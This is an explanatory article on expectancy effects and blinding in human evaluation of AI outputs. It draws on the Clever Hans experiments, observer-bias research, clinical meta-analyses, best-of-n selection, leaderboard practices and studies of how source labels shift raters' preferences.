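# Experimenter expectancy and blinding in human evaluation of AI outputs

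## Clever Hans and the terms of blinding

Human evaluation of AI outputs means asking people to score or compare what an AI system has written, drawn or coded. Developers rely on it where automatic checks are not enough, such as when judging whether a summary is clear. A *rater* is anyone who gives such a judgement, from a paid annotator to a visitor who votes on a public website. Raters have expectations, and so do the researchers who recruit them, choose the prompts and write the instructions. An *expectancy effect* is a change in a result caused by what someone involved in the study expects the result to be. The usual defence is *blinding*, which means withholding information that could bias someone in the study, such as which system produced an output.

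In a *pairwise comparison*, a common form of the task, a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. These choices, or scores, form *preference data*, which developers use to rank and train models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first train a *reward model* to predict which output a rater would prefer, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A bias in the ratings can therefore distort training as well as published rankings. If raters know which answers come from a system they admire and rate those answers higher, the reward model can learn to reward phrasing typical of that system, even though it receives only the text and not the system's name.

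Psychologists and medical researchers encountered expectancy effects long before people began evaluating AI outputs, and most of the vocabulary of blinding comes from their fields. The best-known early case involved a horse named Clever Hans.

### Pfungst's experiments

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was exhibiting a horse called Hans that appeared to add, read, name musical tones and know the calendar. Hans answered mostly by tapping his right forefoot. Fraud was the obvious suspicion, but Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away. That September a commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate signals and found none. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then organised a longer investigation and gave the experiments to a co-worker, Oskar Pfungst. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) sets out the method and the counts.

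In the basic test, an assistant showed a numbered card so that only Hans could see it, and the questioner asked him to tap the number. The questioner then repeated the test knowing the number. Hans got 98% of 42 answers right when the questioner knew the number and 8% of 49 right when nobody present knew it. In one run, with his owner, von Osten, as the questioner, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 that von Osten had not seen, then tapped 8 once von Osten had seen it.

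People had tried single trials of this sort before, but a believer could always reply that the horse was tired or that the odd set-up had confused him. Pfungst alternated between the two conditions, so any tiredness or confusion would affect both.

Hans also did poorly at other tasks when the questioners didn't know the answer. When two people each whispered a number in his ear, so that only he could know the sum, he got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total. He answered 4 of 14 calendar questions correctly in a condition where nobody was supposed to know the answers. But his keeper was present and knew the weekdays of those four dates, so keeping the questioner ignorant was not enough while a bystander knew the answer.

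These tests established that people were supplying the answers, but not how the answers reached the horse. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear a question spoken inwardly. Pfungst, however, got the right number of taps without asking the question at all, even inwardly. He was prepared to test each of the senses in turn and began with sight. He fitted the horse with blinders 15 centimetres square. The questioner stood where Hans could hear but not see him and asked for a number, then stepped forward into view and asked again. Hans answered correctly 6% of the time when the questioner was out of sight and 89% of the time when he was in view. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the failures.

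Both manipulations were needed to identify the cue. Using a questioner who did not know the answer showed that Hans depended on somebody knowing it, but he could have been hearing a whisper or a breath. Hiding the questioner showed that Hans needed to see him, but perhaps only because Hans would not work for a person he could not see. Together, the results leave one explanation, which is that Hans was responding to a visible sign from someone who knew the answer.

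The size of the blinders mattered. Von Osten first offered smaller ones that stood out from the head at a wide angle, and Hans, straining to see the questioner, could sometimes look over the edge. Pfungst therefore counted separately the tests in which he could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner.

| Questioner's position | Large blinders: right answers | Small blinders: right answers |
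|---|---|---|
| Out of sight | 6% of 35 tests | 24% of 25 tests |
| Undecided | 18% of 11 tests | 72% of 39 tests |
| In sight | 89% of 56 tests | 82% of 44 tests |

With the small blinders, it was doubtful in more than a third of the tests whether Hans could see the questioner, and in those tests he did nearly as well as with the questioner in plain view. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight. By that count, Hans was right in about 34 of 64 "blinded" tests (53%), which would suggest that he did not need to see anyone. A Berlin newspaper reported this conclusion in December 1904. This kind of blinding failure, in which someone learns or correctly guesses what the study was meant to withhold, is called *unblinding*. A failed blind can do more harm than an openly unblinded test because readers trust it. In AI evaluations, a model's writing style can unblind raters by revealing which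 model wrote the output.

The sign was a tiny upward jerk of the questioner's head. After asking a question, the questioner bent slightly forward to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up and Hans stopped. The questioners did this without meaning to, and onlookers who did not know what to look for never saw it. To check that the jerk came before the horse's reaction, one observer timed the man and another timed the horse. Over 127 measurements the gap averaged 0.45 seconds, of which Pfungst attributed 0.15 to measurement error. The timings for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, were messy, and in some series the order was reversed.

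Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results. In 29 of 30 attempts, the questioner got Hans to start tapping just by lowering his own head slightly.

### Two routes from an expectation to a result

The questioner's expectation changed what Hans did, and observers counted his taps correctly. An expectation can also change what the observer perceives or records without affecting the subject, which is called *observer bias*. An automatic tap-counter would prevent an observer's miscounts, but it would not have helped explain Hans's performance.

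People respond to an experimenter's expectations too. Social psychologists had published many reports of priming, in which a cue, such as a set of words about power, changes how people behave on a later, unrelated task. Gilder and Heerey (2018), in *The role of experimenter belief in social priming*, suspected that experimenters who knew each participant's condition were producing some of these effects. In their first experiment, neither participants nor experimenters knew the condition, and the expected effect did not appear. In four further experiments, they varied the prime and the experimenter's belief about it independently. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters’ Expectations May Shape Priming Results*, the experimenter typed "high power" or "low power" into a computer, which gave the participant that condition half of the time and secretly gave the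 opposite one otherwise.

Participants unscrambled sentences that contained the prime, then did a task that varied by experiment, such as sorting words at speed or deciding how much risk to take. Their behaviour matched the prime the experimenter believed they had received, not the one they had actually received. They also rated their experimenter, and tended to find the experimenter friendlier and more trustworthy when the experimenter believed they were in the high-power condition. So the experimenters' manner probably varied with their beliefs, though these ratings cannot identify which gesture or tone influenced participants, whereas Pfungst could identify the head jerk that cued Hans.

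To isolate observer bias, the subject must be unable to respond to the observer. In *Observer bias in animal behaviour research*, Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) met this condition by showing veterinary students the same recordings of farm animals twice, with the second copy slightly altered to prevent recognition. The students received true background information with one copy and false information with the other. They scored cattle as panting harder when they believed the day had been 5 °C warmer than it was, and saw more positive emotions in hens when they believed the birds came from an organic farm. The recorded animals could not react to the students' expectations, so the whole difference arose in the scoring. A rater who reads a stored AI answer is in the same position, because the text stays the same whatever the rater is told about its source.

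Older results often do not separate the two routes. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) describes an early experiment with students and laboratory rats. All the rats were ordinary, but students who believed that theirs had been bred to solve mazes recorded better performances than students who believed the opposite. The students both ran the rats and kept the records, so the rats may really have performed differently.

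Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, observed both routes in one study. A famous 1996 experiment had found that people walk more slowly down a corridor after a word puzzle full of terms associated with old age. Doyen and colleagues repeated it with 120 participants, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch and experimenters who did not know which puzzle each participant had done. They found no slowing. They then recruited ten new experimenters, led half to expect slower walking after the old-age puzzle and half to expect faster walking, and made each participant's condition obvious to the experimenters. This time the experimenters timed the walk by hand as well as with the sensors.

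When the experimenters expected participants who had done the old-age puzzle to walk more slowly, those participants did, taking 6.95 seconds by the sensors against 6.52 for the others. When the experimenters expected them to walk faster, the sensors registered no difference (6.07 seconds against 6.01), but the experimenters' stopwatches showed the predicted speeding up (5.80 against 6.43). The experiment is a strong demonstration that expectations can affect both how participants behave and how experimenters measure them, and that automatic measurement removes only the second effect. Ten experimenters with five participants each is a small sample for judging the size of either effect.

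### Who does not know what

*Participant expectancy* is the expectancy effect that arises when participants act or report according to their own expectations, as when a patient who knows that a tablet is a promising new painkiller reports less pain. *Demand characteristics* are features of a study from which participants can infer the answer the researcher hopes for, such as a survey's opening line that thanks people for "helping us show how far our assistant has come". The two can conflict, since a participant may privately doubt that the assistant has improved and still give the answer that seems welcome. Klein, Doyen and colleagues, in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, class demand characteristics and experimenter bias together as the classical issues of experimental method.

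Raters of AI outputs are both observers and participants in a study. Observer bias applies to them because they measure the output. They also read instructions that somebody wrote with some result in mind, so that person's expectations can influence them.

The terms for degrees of blinding come from medicine and biology, and Holman and colleagues give their usual meanings. In a *single-blind* study, the subjects do not know which treatment they are getting, but the people who collect the data do. For example, patients might take unmarked tablets while the doctor who scores their recovery has a list of who got which treatment. In a *double-blind* study, neither the subjects nor the data collectors know, perhaps because a pharmacist keeps the list locked away until the scoring is over.

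The terms "single-blind" and "double-blind" do not carry over neatly from medical trials to AI evaluation. Single-blinding in a medical trial leaves the assessors informed. In an AI evaluation, the thing under test is a model and the raters are the assessors, so "single-blind" may well mean that the raters do not know which model wrote what. In a double-blind pairwise comparison, neither the raters nor the researchers who deal with them would know which system wrote which answer. Software could shuffle each pair, for instance, and keep the key until the last vote is in. Medical researchers have trouble with "double blind" too, and Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) call it an ambiguous concept in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. It is safer to state who was blinded and to what.

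In machine learning, "Clever Hans" often means a model that gets right answers by exploiting a spurious feature of its data, such as an image classifier that detects horses from a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. This differs from experimenter expectancy because the tag is in the pictures whether or not anyone hopes for a result. Blinding everyone involved would not remove it, so the remedy is to test on pictures without the tag. A language model that picks up the answer its questioner wants from the wording of the prompt is more like the original horse.

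### What blinding is worth

Holman and colleagues paired published experiments in evolutionary biology on similar questions, one blind and one not. Across 83 usable pairs, the nonblind experiment had the larger effect by an average of 0.55 in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. Conventionally, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The raw average probably overstates the gap. The median difference was 0.38, and a formal meta-analysis put it at 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.025 to 0.55), an inflation of about 27%. Holman and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs show only a correlation, because experimenters who work blind may also be more careful in other ways. For 73 of 93 blind papers, the first comparable paper they came across was not blind.

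The bias can be much larger for particular measurements. In introducing their survey of 492 articles in ecology, evolution and behaviour, Kardish et al. (2015) cite estimates of herbivore damage to woody plants that were nearly 500% higher without blinding than with it.

Clinical trials offer a cleaner comparison, because in some trials two assessors judged the same patients, one who knew the treatment and one who didn't. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients and yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial they took the odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower number favours the treatment. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors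 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%. In individual trials, this ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and in at least one the bias probably ran against the new treatment.

A few errors were enough to cause this bias. In the trials with data on agreement, the two assessors agreed about a median of 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the bias. The errors mattered because they were uneven between groups. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients, but only 18% fewer in the control groups. Raters who share an expectation can agree very well, so high agreement between raters, which researchers often offer as proof of quality, does not show that an AI evaluation is unbiased.

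Later syntheses find bias in the same direction but disagree about its size. They express it as a ratio of odds ratios, where a figure below 1 means that unblinded results make the treatment look better than blinded results do. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, found a ratio of 0.69 for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes, with high-certainty evidence. For unblinded patients reporting on themselves, whose expectancy can affect their reports, they found a much larger bias, 0.36, with moderate-certainty evidence. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled three studies that compared assessors within the same trials and found a ratio of 0.86. They describe the overall effects of blinding as modest. These reviews draw on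 overlapping literature, so their agreement should not count as several independent confirmations.

Two large studies found almost no average effect of blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues compared blinded with unblinded trials within 142 meta-analyses, covering 1,153 trials. For subjective outcomes reported by observers, the ratio was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), which means no average exaggeration. Hirst, Howick and colleagues (2014), in *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials*, made the same comparison for animal experiments, using systematic reviews of treatments for stroke, multiple sclerosis and other conditions. Across 7,140 comparisons, effects were only 0.01 standard deviations smaller under blind assessment, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

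Neither result shows that observers are immune to expectation. Both compare trials that used blinding with trials that did not, and the two groups differ in other ways that can hide a bias or mimic one. Comparing two assessors of the same patient avoids this problem, so the within-trial figures deserve more weight. Moustgaard and colleagues list confounding and misclassified trials among the possible explanations for their null result, and still recommend blinding. But the null results do count against correcting every unblinded finding by subtracting a third, because the bias in a given study may be zero, large, or in the opposite direction.

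The type of outcome explains some of this variation. In the animal data, blinding reduced effects on behaviour scores by 0.06 standard deviations but made no significant difference to effects on the volume of brain tissue destroyed by a stroke. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, concluded that bias in human trials is on average greatest for subjective outcomes. In the trials collected by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, though there were too few trials to establish the trend statistically. Moustgaard and colleagues found no clear trend.

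Researchers cannot always tell in advance which outcomes are subjective. Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024), in *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, showed 81 students the same video of some 200 pigeons, after sending each student a text that described the birds as either near starvation or overfed. The researchers expected bias in the students' rough estimates of how many birds were feeding, and much less in their counts of a single bird's pecks. The estimates showed no clear bias, but students who expected hungry pigeons counted 11.4 pecks a minute, and those who expected sated ones counted 4.1 fewer. The students were free to choose which pigeon to watch, and Keaney and colleagues think that expectation affected the counts through the choice of a busy bird more than through the counting. The effect appeared only when they sorted students by the expectation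 each one reported, which in 24 cases contradicted the text the student had received, so the finding is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would provide.

Any step that a study leaves to someone's discretion, including the choice of what to score, therefore exposes the outcome to expectancy bias. Most human ratings of AI outputs are highly exposed, because no instrument can measure which of two answers is more helpful. Whether a program passes its tests is less exposed, but a researcher who knows which model wrote each program can still bias the result by choosing which programs to test.

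## Deciding whose knowledge to restrict

People make judgment calls at many steps of a human evaluation of AI outputs, and hiding the models' names from the raters protects only one of those steps. The term "double-blind" does little to identify the others. Prompts take the place of a drug trial's patients, but they have no expectations. If the raters are blind, "double" must therefore refer to someone on the research staff, and readers cannot tell who.

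Two surveys show that the meaning of "double-blind" varies widely in medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, cites a survey of 200 trials reported as double-blind, which had blinded 18 different combinations of people. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey in which investigators gave 15 different meanings for the term and typically thought their own was the most common.

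AI evaluators have the same problem. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the data company Surge AI ran what it called a double-blind comparison with the older GPT-4o. The raters did not know which model was which. Surge AI's staff then computed the totals and read individual conversations, but the company's account doesn't mention hiding the models' names from them.

### The roles in an evaluation

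Monaghan and colleagues list as many as 11 groups that a clinical trial might blind. They treat blinding as a matter of degree, so restricting what some people know is worthwhile even when others have to know everything. A shorter list is enough for an AI evaluation.

| Role | What the person usually knows | How it could bias the result | Can someone withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the tasks | Which model is new and what it does well | Favours tasks that suit one model | Partly: a script can draw tasks at random from real requests |
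| Writes the prompts | The hoped-for result, and often how one model responds | Tunes the wording to one model or hints at the answer | Partly: an outsider can write them before either model runs |
| Picks the outputs | Which model wrote each one | Keeps the best of several attempts for one model | Yes: a script can take the first attempt |
| Writes the instructions | The hoped-for result, and perhaps some outputs | Rewards habits typical of one model | Partly: the writer need not see any outputs |
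| Rates | The text, and sometimes its source | Scores according to expectation | The name, yes; the style, often not |
| Excludes data | The scores and the models' names | Drops inconvenient ratings | Yes: codes can replace the names |
| Analyses | The scores and the models' names | Chooses a flattering measure or test | Yes: codes can replace the names |

In a small team, one person may fill every role except rater. Replacing model names with codes does little to blind an analyst who picked the outputs the week before and remembers which prompts went well for which model.

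### An invented comparison

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new assistant gives better answers than its old one. Raters will see 200 pairs of answers, without the assistants' names and in random order. Suppose also that the two assistants are equally good overall, so in a fair test, raters should prefer the new one in about 50% of pairs.

The project lead chooses the tasks. The team has spent months improving document summaries, so most of the 200 tasks are summaries, which the new assistant does better. The lead includes few short factual questions, which it does worse. The votes may be accurate for summaries and still misrepresent how the assistants compare overall. Surge AI also restricted its topics, to personal matters such as venting and life advice, but it disclosed the restriction.

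An engineer writes the prompts with the new assistant open in another window and rewords any request it handles badly, but doesn't do this for the old assistant. Language models usually give a different answer each time, and some of the new assistant's first attempts open clumsily, so when collecting answers the engineer runs it four times per prompt and keeps the best one, but runs the old assistant only once. Meanwhile, a colleague who has read some of the new assistant's long summaries writes instructions for raters to reward completeness.

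The raters then do their work honestly, without knowing which assistant wrote what.

Next, someone has to decide how to count refusals. Say the new assistant refused 20 of the 200 prompts and won 95 of the other 180 comparisons. Its win rate is 53% if the team drops the refusals as "technical failures" and 47.5% if the team counts them as losses. Either rule is defensible, but anyone who knows which assistant refused can tell which rule will help it. Finally, the analyst finds that the new assistant leads on helpfulness and ties on accuracy, and puts helpfulness in the headline.

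### Choosing among several outputs

The engineer's habit of keeping the best of four answers could do more damage than any other step here. Suppose the "new" and "old" assistants are the same model. The four "new" attempts and the one "old" attempt are then five answers from the same source, each equally likely to be the best. If the raters share the engineer's taste, they will prefer the "new" assistant 80% of the time, because four of the five answers came from it.

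Choosing the best of *n* attempts can produce a win rate of up to *n*/(*n* + 1) against a single attempt by the same model, which is 67% with just two attempts. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this limit in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The real win rate will usually be lower because raters and engineers disagree about what is good, and if their tastes were unrelated, selection would not raise it at all.

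Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, tested how hand-picking a model's outputs affects raters' choices. They gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the opening lines of poems by professional poets and had it write the rest. Some raters saw poems that the researchers had picked as GPT-2's best attempts, and others saw attempts drawn at random. Each of the 384 raters judged ten pairs, choosing between GPT-2's poem and the poet's own. Raters chose GPT-2's poem 33% of the time when it was drawn at random and 38% when it was hand-picked.

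Selection had a larger effect on whether people could recognise the AI. A separate group of 185 raters tried to identify the human poem, with a cash reward for accuracy. They averaged 6.55 correct answers out of 10 when GPT-2's poems were chosen at random. When the poems were hand-picked, the average was 5.37, which was not significantly better than guessing. The claim in the paper's subtitle that people cannot tell AI poetry from human poetry was therefore true only of the poems the researchers had chosen. Current models write far better than GPT-2, and if their attempts at the same prompt also vary less in quality, selection will matter less.

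The remedy is to select outputs by a rule that leaves no room for taste. *GPT Poetry* describes an experiment that used the first five poems ChatGPT-3.5 produced for each poet, regardless of quality. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording how an evaluation was done, includes a question about whether a script chose the outputs at random or a person chose them by hand. Taking every tenth output does not count as random. Testing the best of several answers is legitimate only if the product itself generates several and shows the customer the best. The selection is then part of the system, and software should do it in the test exactly as it would for a customer.

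Companies can also select among whole models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the site and Google had 10. Each score depends partly on luck because it is based on a limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

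Some of that gain may be real, since a company that releases its best version gives users a better model. The part due to luck is bias, which blind voting does not reduce. Some of the paper's authors had entered models from Cohere, a smaller competitor, on the same leaderboard, so they had a stake, which they disclose.

### Excluding and analysing data without the names

A dispute over min-p, a rule for choosing each next word as a language model writes, shows how much the last two roles can matter. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues reported that raters consistently scored text written with min-p higher than text written with an older rule, top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch reexamined the raters' scores for *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) and found that Nguyen and colleagues had left out a third of them, which were for a second older rule called basic sampling. Nguyen and colleagues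 later added the missing scores to a table.

The claim of consistency also rested on a single test that pooled all the settings, including one in which top-p had, in Schaeffer and colleagues' view, a badly chosen value. When they ran 12 separate comparisons, min-p had a significant lead in five, and in only one after correcting for multiple tests. They analysed only the settings meant to produce varied text, a choice they made when they already had the data, though they give reasons for it, including public advice from the original authors. Blinding the raters could not have prevented any of these decisions, but the dispute doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead or that expectation caused the omissions.

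Blinding the analyst could have prevented some of them. Born (2024), in *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*, describes a procedure for mouse experiments that transfers easily. In an AI evaluation it would go like this:

1. A colleague outside the project gives every output a random identifier and tosses a coin to decide which model is "1" and which is "2".
2. The raters' scores go into a file under the identifiers alone.
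3. The colleague tells the analyst which identifiers belong to group 1 and which to group 2, but not which model is which.
4. The analyst finishes the exclusions and the tests, and only then does the colleague reveal the key.

Similar arrangements are established practice in medicine. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, includes an example in which the analysts work only with coded groups. But an analyst who expects the new model to win will assume that the coded group with the higher average is the new model, so it is safer to finish the exclusions before step 3, while the analyst has no groups to compare.

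Born points out that people who know that certain samples belong together may score them alike, even if they don't know what the samples are. A rater who sees the label "Model A" throughout a session may let an early impression of it affect later scores, and a single giveaway phrase would identify the model behind all the answers with that label. Surge AI avoided this by shuffling the labels for each conversation. Born also suggests using assessors who do not know the aim of the study, which here would mean not telling raters that one of the models is new.

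Preregistration deals with choices that nobody can make blind. Researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data, when they cannot yet know which choices will favor the result they want. For human evaluation, *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) recommends stating in advance, among other things, how the team will select outputs and process responses. The rule for refusals also belongs in the preregistration.

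A team can still try many versions of a test before it registers one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the version chosen. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for a number seen earlier to pull a later estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. Vaccaro's proposed template therefore requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. The template is meant for experiments on AI agents, but human evaluation has the same problem. Raters are expensive, while generating answers and looking them over privately costs almost nothing, so most unreported searching probably happens before any rater sees an answer.

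### Text quality or reception of the product

The team first has to decide what it wants to estimate. A *source label* is a statement, shown with an output, of who or what produced it, and the *label effect* is the change in ratings that the label causes when the output stays the same. If the team wants to know which model writes better answers, it should hide the source to exclude the label effect. If it wants to know how customers will receive a product with a well-known name, it should include the label effect, because the name is part of what it is measuring.

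The launch of GPT-5 shows how much preferences can differ between blinded and unblinded users. Users who knew they had lost GPT-4o complained so loudly that OpenAI restored it as an option about a day after retiring it. Yet VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* reports that among people who tried an anonymous developer's blind test and posted their results, a slight majority preferred GPT-5. In Surge AI's test, raters preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but with 850 conversations, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

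These results do not isolate a label effect, because too much else differed. The developer told both models to give short answers without formatting, whereas Surge AI's raters wrote their own prompts on emotional topics. The complaints were also about more than the text. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, traces them to the router, the software that decides which version of the model answers each request. Both blind tests used one fixed version, so neither tested the product people were complaining about.

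Open evaluation has good arguments in its favor. Customers know which model they are using, so a blind test measures a situation that rarely arises. Medical researchers accept this argument for pragmatic trials, which aim to show how a treatment works in ordinary practice, where patients know what they are taking. Knowing the source can also help a rater judge whether an answer is correct. If a rater who is not a pharmacist reads two equally fluent answers about a drug dose, and one comes from a system with a long record of correct doses, the rater is right to trust that answer more. A blind test withholds that information.

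The trouble with this second argument is that people run evaluations to establish such records. If raters score a system partly on its reputation, the result will add to that reputation without adding any evidence. It would be better to give the raters a reference book or hire pharmacists.

According to Monaghan and colleagues, medical critics of blinding mainly object to blinding patients and clinicians, and there is still broad agreement on blinding those who assess outcomes. A rater who reads stored answers is assessing outcomes, so the critics' objections are not enough to justify open evaluation. Blinding can also be expensive in medicine, where it may require a sham operation, but removing a model's name from a text costs very little.

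A team that wants both estimates can add an open arm to a blind test by randomly assigning some raters to see the names. The blind arm measures the text, and the difference between the arms measures the label effect. Köbis and Mossink made this comparison by telling half of their raters which poem was GPT-2's, and found no significant difference. A team that runs only an open test cannot separate the two effects afterwards because, as Monaghan and colleagues warn, no statistical technique can reliably remove the bias. If the same raters serve in both arms, they must do the blind part first. Even an open arm will miss the attachment people form to a model over months of use, which a company can measure only by studying its own customers.

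## Hiding who produced the output

Researchers who study label effects usually give raters false labels as well as true ones, so that some are told a person wrote a text and others are told a machine wrote the same text. They use two main designs.

### Blind, true and reversed labels

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had the language model GPT-4 write its own version of each passage. Then 556 people each judged five pairs, choosing the passage that better matched a given style, such as Cockney or science fiction. One group saw the passages labeled only "A" and "B", a second saw them labeled with the true author's name, and a third saw the names swapped.

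Raters chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time when blind, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with reversed labels. The two groups that saw labels differed only in which label each passage carried, so the label effect is 61.5 − 47.8 = 13.7 percentage points.

The blind arm splits the 13.7-point difference between false and true labels into two parts. True labels lowered GPT-4's result by 7.5 points (from 55.3 to 47.8), and false labels raised it by 6.2 (from 55.3 to 61.5). The 7.5 is more relevant to whether an unblinded evaluation can be trusted, because evaluations that show labels normally show true ones. The 13.7 is nearly twice the distortion expected in such an evaluation.

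Blind raters preferred GPT-4's versions to the human ones by a small but statistically significant margin. The true labels masked this preference, making the two appear evenly matched.

Every labelled pair carried both labels, so the results don't show whether raters marked the AI down or the human up. The human label also named Queneau, a celebrated author, and some of the 13.7 points may be due to his fame. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", using only language models as judges, and found a similar effect.

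### Crossing the true source with the label

The second design suits outputs that raters score one at a time. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, asked 40 people without medical backgrounds how far they trusted written answers to health questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Professionals had written some of the answers and OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the others. Each answer carried either a human label or an AI label, regardless of who had really written it. Every participant read 12 answers and never saw the same one under both labels. Crossing two sources with two labels gives four average scores:

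| Who wrote the answer | Human label | AI label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 | 0.14 |
| Source effect | 0.25 | 0.22 | |

Comparing ratings across a row gives the label effect, and comparing them down a column gives the *source effect*, the difference caused by who produced the output when the label is held fixed. Trust ratings were 0.25 points higher for GPT-4o's answers than for the professionals' when both were labeled as human, and 0.22 points higher when both were labeled as AI.

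An ordinary unblinded evaluation, in which every label is true, contains only two of these four cells: the professionals' answers under the human label (3.67) and GPT-4o's under the AI label (3.78). GPT-4o's answers lead by only 0.11, because their text raised their ratings by 0.25 and the AI label lowered them by 0.14. The label therefore removes about half of their advantage. If its effect had been twice as large, the professionals would have scored higher in the unblinded evaluation.

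These averages are a better guide than the paper's significance tests, because its text and table give different p-values for both effects. The averages are still rough because the study had only 40 participants and scores typically varied by about 0.6 points around each average.

Sun and colleagues had no unlabelled condition, so their experiment also can't show whether the human label raised trust or the AI label lowered it. To find out, a team can have raters score single outputs from both sources under three conditions: no label, a human label and an AI label. The unlabelled condition gives a blind score for each source, which the team can compare with the scores under each label.

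### How large the effect is

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) applied the three-arm design to more everyday writing and found larger shifts. It used 200 human texts for each of three tasks: rephrasing a Wikipedia introduction, summarising a news article and arguing for an opinion. Three language models did the same tasks at similar lengths. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then made 16,200 choices between the human and AI versions. The table shows how often raters in both experiments chose the AI text.

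| Experiment and task | Blind | True labels | Reversed labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin, matching a style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, summarising | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, persuading | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |

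The "over 30%" preference for text labeled as human in the paper's abstract is a relative increase, which is easy to misread as percentage points. For rephrasing, true labels raised the human text's share from 48.8% to 64.8%, a gain of 16 points, or about a third of the starting value. Before choosing, raters in the blind arm had to guess which text a human had written, so they were already thinking about authorship when they judged quality. Haverals and Martin avoided this problem by never mentioning AI to their blind group.

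When raters must choose between two similar texts, a slight preference can cause a large swing in votes. If raters' impressions of the difference between two equally good texts follow a bell curve centred on zero, each text wins half the time. A label that shifts those impressions by 0.4 standard deviations, conventionally a small to medium effect, would give the favoured text about 66% of the votes. Zhu and colleagues' raters could barely tell the human and AI texts apart, so differences between the texts could do little to offset the effect of a label.

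*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025) is at the other extreme. The researchers took 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, each with a human answer, and collected answers from four language models. The 846 participants each saw up to five questions, with one human and one AI answer per question, and only some participants were told which was which. Both groups favored the AI answers, although the title suggests that people stopped favoring them once they knew the source.

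Knowing the source raised the log-odds of choosing the human answer by 0.109. This multiplies the odds by about 1.12 and changes the share of human answers chosen by less than three percentage points, whatever the starting share. Even this small effect is uncertain, because Parshakov and colleagues clustered their standard errors by gender, which leaves too few groups to estimate those errors reliably. They also describe earlier research in which readers rated text higher when told that human experts had written it, while learning of AI involvement made little difference. If that pattern is general, some of what looks like prejudice against AI is a preference for text credited to people.

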